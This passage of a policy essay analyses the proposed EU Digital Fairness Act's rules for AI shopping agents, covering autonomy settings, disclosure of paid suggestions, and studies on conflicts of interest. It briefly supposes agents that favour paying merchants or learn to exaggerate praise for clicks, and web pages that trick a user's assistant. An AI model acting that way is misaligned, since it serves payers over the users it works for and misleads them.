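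The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), numbered COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the substance of the directive, including the list of banned practices, and add a chapter on digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

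Article 26 applies to traders that offer consumers an "automated system". The Act defines this as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Software that asks for approval every time is still covered. A law firm quoted by Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* says the definition may also cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules, because it doesn't depend on the EU's legal definition of AI.

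When someone first uses such a system, they would have to choose how much it may do alone. They could confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the system enter into contracts without asking. They could change this setting at any time.

Article 26(4)(b) requires an agent to tell the user if a merchant is paying its provider to suggest a contract, or if the provider's ties to the merchant create a conflict of interest. The agent must then wait for the user to confirm. Both requirements apply even if the user has chosen full autonomy. Legal 500 describes the clause as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification" and cites the examples in the Act's explanatory recitals, sponsored suggestions and a merchant's preference for its own products.

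Suppose the resident has told the assistant to subscribe to any useful local newspaper for up to $12 a month. If no newspaper has paid the operator, the assistant can subscribe on its own. If the newspaper it picks has promised the operator $99 for the sale, the assistant has to disclose the payment and wait for the resident's answer. An operator that takes commissions would therefore have a less convenient product than one that charges its users.

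The clause goes further than a label because the contract can't go ahead until the user responds. But a user who has to confirm twenty purchases a week in which the assistant has a conflict of interest may start to approve them without reading the disclosures. The resident would also learn less from a disclosure that the assistant "may have a commercial relationship" with the newspaper than from "the newspaper pays us $99 if you subscribe".

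### Would it cover what people read?

The clause applies when an agent proposes a contract, and most of an assistant's choices about news don't involve one. A newspaper subscription or a paid film rental is clearly a contract. Including a free article in the morning briefing probably doesn't involve a contract, even if the publisher paid for the placement. A free article that requires registration is harder to classify, because EU law treats some exchanges of personal data for digital content as consumer contracts.

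The Act's other rules might cover the briefing. The Act would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Misleading practices are unlawful when they affect such decisions, so an operator that sold places in the briefing while presenting it as the user's own selection could break the general rules even if nobody bought anything. A regulator would have to show that the hidden payments were likely to affect whether people kept using the service, which is harder than showing that a disclosure required by Article 26 was missing.

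Article 26 also does little about TIME's advertisements, because it binds the company that provides the agent, while the advertiser pays the publisher. The words "any conflict of interest" might cover some other ties between the provider and the publisher. Perplexity, for instance, licenses TIME's content, and its agent might one day propose a TIME subscription. Whether a licence creates a conflict would depend on its terms, and an agent that mentioned every licence would often interrupt its users.

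Article 26 would impose duties on a newspaper that offered readers an agent that could conclude contracts for them, but not on one that merely sent a pitch to someone else's assistant. The second newspaper would still be subject to the general rules on misleading and aggressive practices and to Article 10, which prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. A court could read "otherwise distort" to include a page that distorts the consumer's choice by tricking their assistant, although the drafters were plainly thinking of people using screens.

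The proposal's rules on influencers are stricter with advertisers. Article 11 would require influencers to disclose paid promotion in each communication, and the brands behind them to make sure they do. Rijo (2026), in *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks*, interprets this as covering advertising agencies too. A similar rule for advertisements aimed at machines would give the Project Management Institute a reason to check whether its label still appears in AI answers. Mobian could check this while it measures the institute's visibility.

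Article 27 would relax some information duties when both sides of a deal are automated. That is sensible if the agents exchange the same facts in another form. If they don't, the user could know less about a subscription that two agents negotiated than about one bought on a newspaper's website.

A breach of any duty in the new chapter would automatically count as unfair, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, each country would have to allow fines of at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission can't enforce these rules directly today, but a parallel reform would give it that power (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). The Act itself would apply 12 months after it entered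 into force.

### Labels, loyalty or both

The count of lost disclosures mentioned in the section on TIME comes from GetCited, whose author sells placements on websites and gains if brands believe that commercial pages get into AI answers. It found a disclosure on 25.4 per cent of cited pages and at least one such page behind 86 per cent of answers. The second figure is so much higher because an answer can cite several pages. If each cited page has a 25.4 per cent chance of carrying a disclosure, an answer with seven independent sources has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Many of these disclosures may concern something minor, such as a commission on a link at the bottom of a page, so the 86 per cent doesn't mean that advertisers bought most of the advice.

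Pachal thinks loyalty matters more than labels because nearly every shopping answer would need a label. That is a good argument against labelling whole answers, but not against labelling pages. A label separates a quarter of the pages GetCited counted from the rest, which helps an assistant decide how much to believe each one, since even a perfectly loyal assistant can't discount a payment it doesn't know about.

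The investigation and the weekly column from the worked example show how much this can matter. Suppose half of all investigations come with bought praise, regardless of quality. Of the rest, independent critics praise 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad. Without labels, praise has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which raises the probability that the investigation is good from 0.3 to 0.36, just enough for the assistant to choose it. The resident gets 1.65 on average, compared with 1.5 from always reading the column.

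With labels, the assistant ignores bought praise and acts only on independent praise, which raises the probability to 0.56 and the resident's average to 1.95. The assistant is equally loyal with or without labels, but with them its attention to praise earns the resident 45 cents a choice instead of 15.

Labelling rules are also easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty. An inspector can fetch a page and see whether it discloses the payment, whereas proving that an assistant favours a newspaper takes repeated tests and often the operator's help. If the law required only loyalty, most users would be unable to tell whether their assistant was loyal.

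Pachal's argument is much stronger when the operator itself takes the money. In the book experiment, more than half of the readers who saw labels still chose a sponsored book, because the adviser was working to sell it. US Senator Mark Warner's AI Agent Act would address this directly by requiring large platforms' own agents to stay loyal to users, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents.

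### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who could look more closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

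Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators took off about $3 when they didn't know and $6 when they did, so they took off about $3 more to correct for suggestions that were about $4 higher. They earned less with the disclosure than without it.

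Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect people to discount what they hear, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Only the first seems likely to matter much for a publisher's agent. An agent rewarded for clicks could learn that labelled pitches need stronger praise, even if it has nothing like a conscience.

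An assistant can also estimate the exaggeration better than a person guessing the value of a jar of coins, because it can keep records. But the records have to come from labelled pitches. If it had learned from undisclosed advice that interested advisers add $3.50, and subtracted that from the $24 they suggested under disclosure, its estimate would still be $4 too high. For praise it can't check, the safest approach is still to ignore it entirely, since an agent then gains nothing by exaggerating.

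The advisers in that experiment couldn't turn down the incentive. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Operators can also choose whether to accept newspapers' commissions. Under Article 26, an operator that refused them could let its assistant subscribe without asking the user first, while one that accepted them would have to explain each payment to the user.
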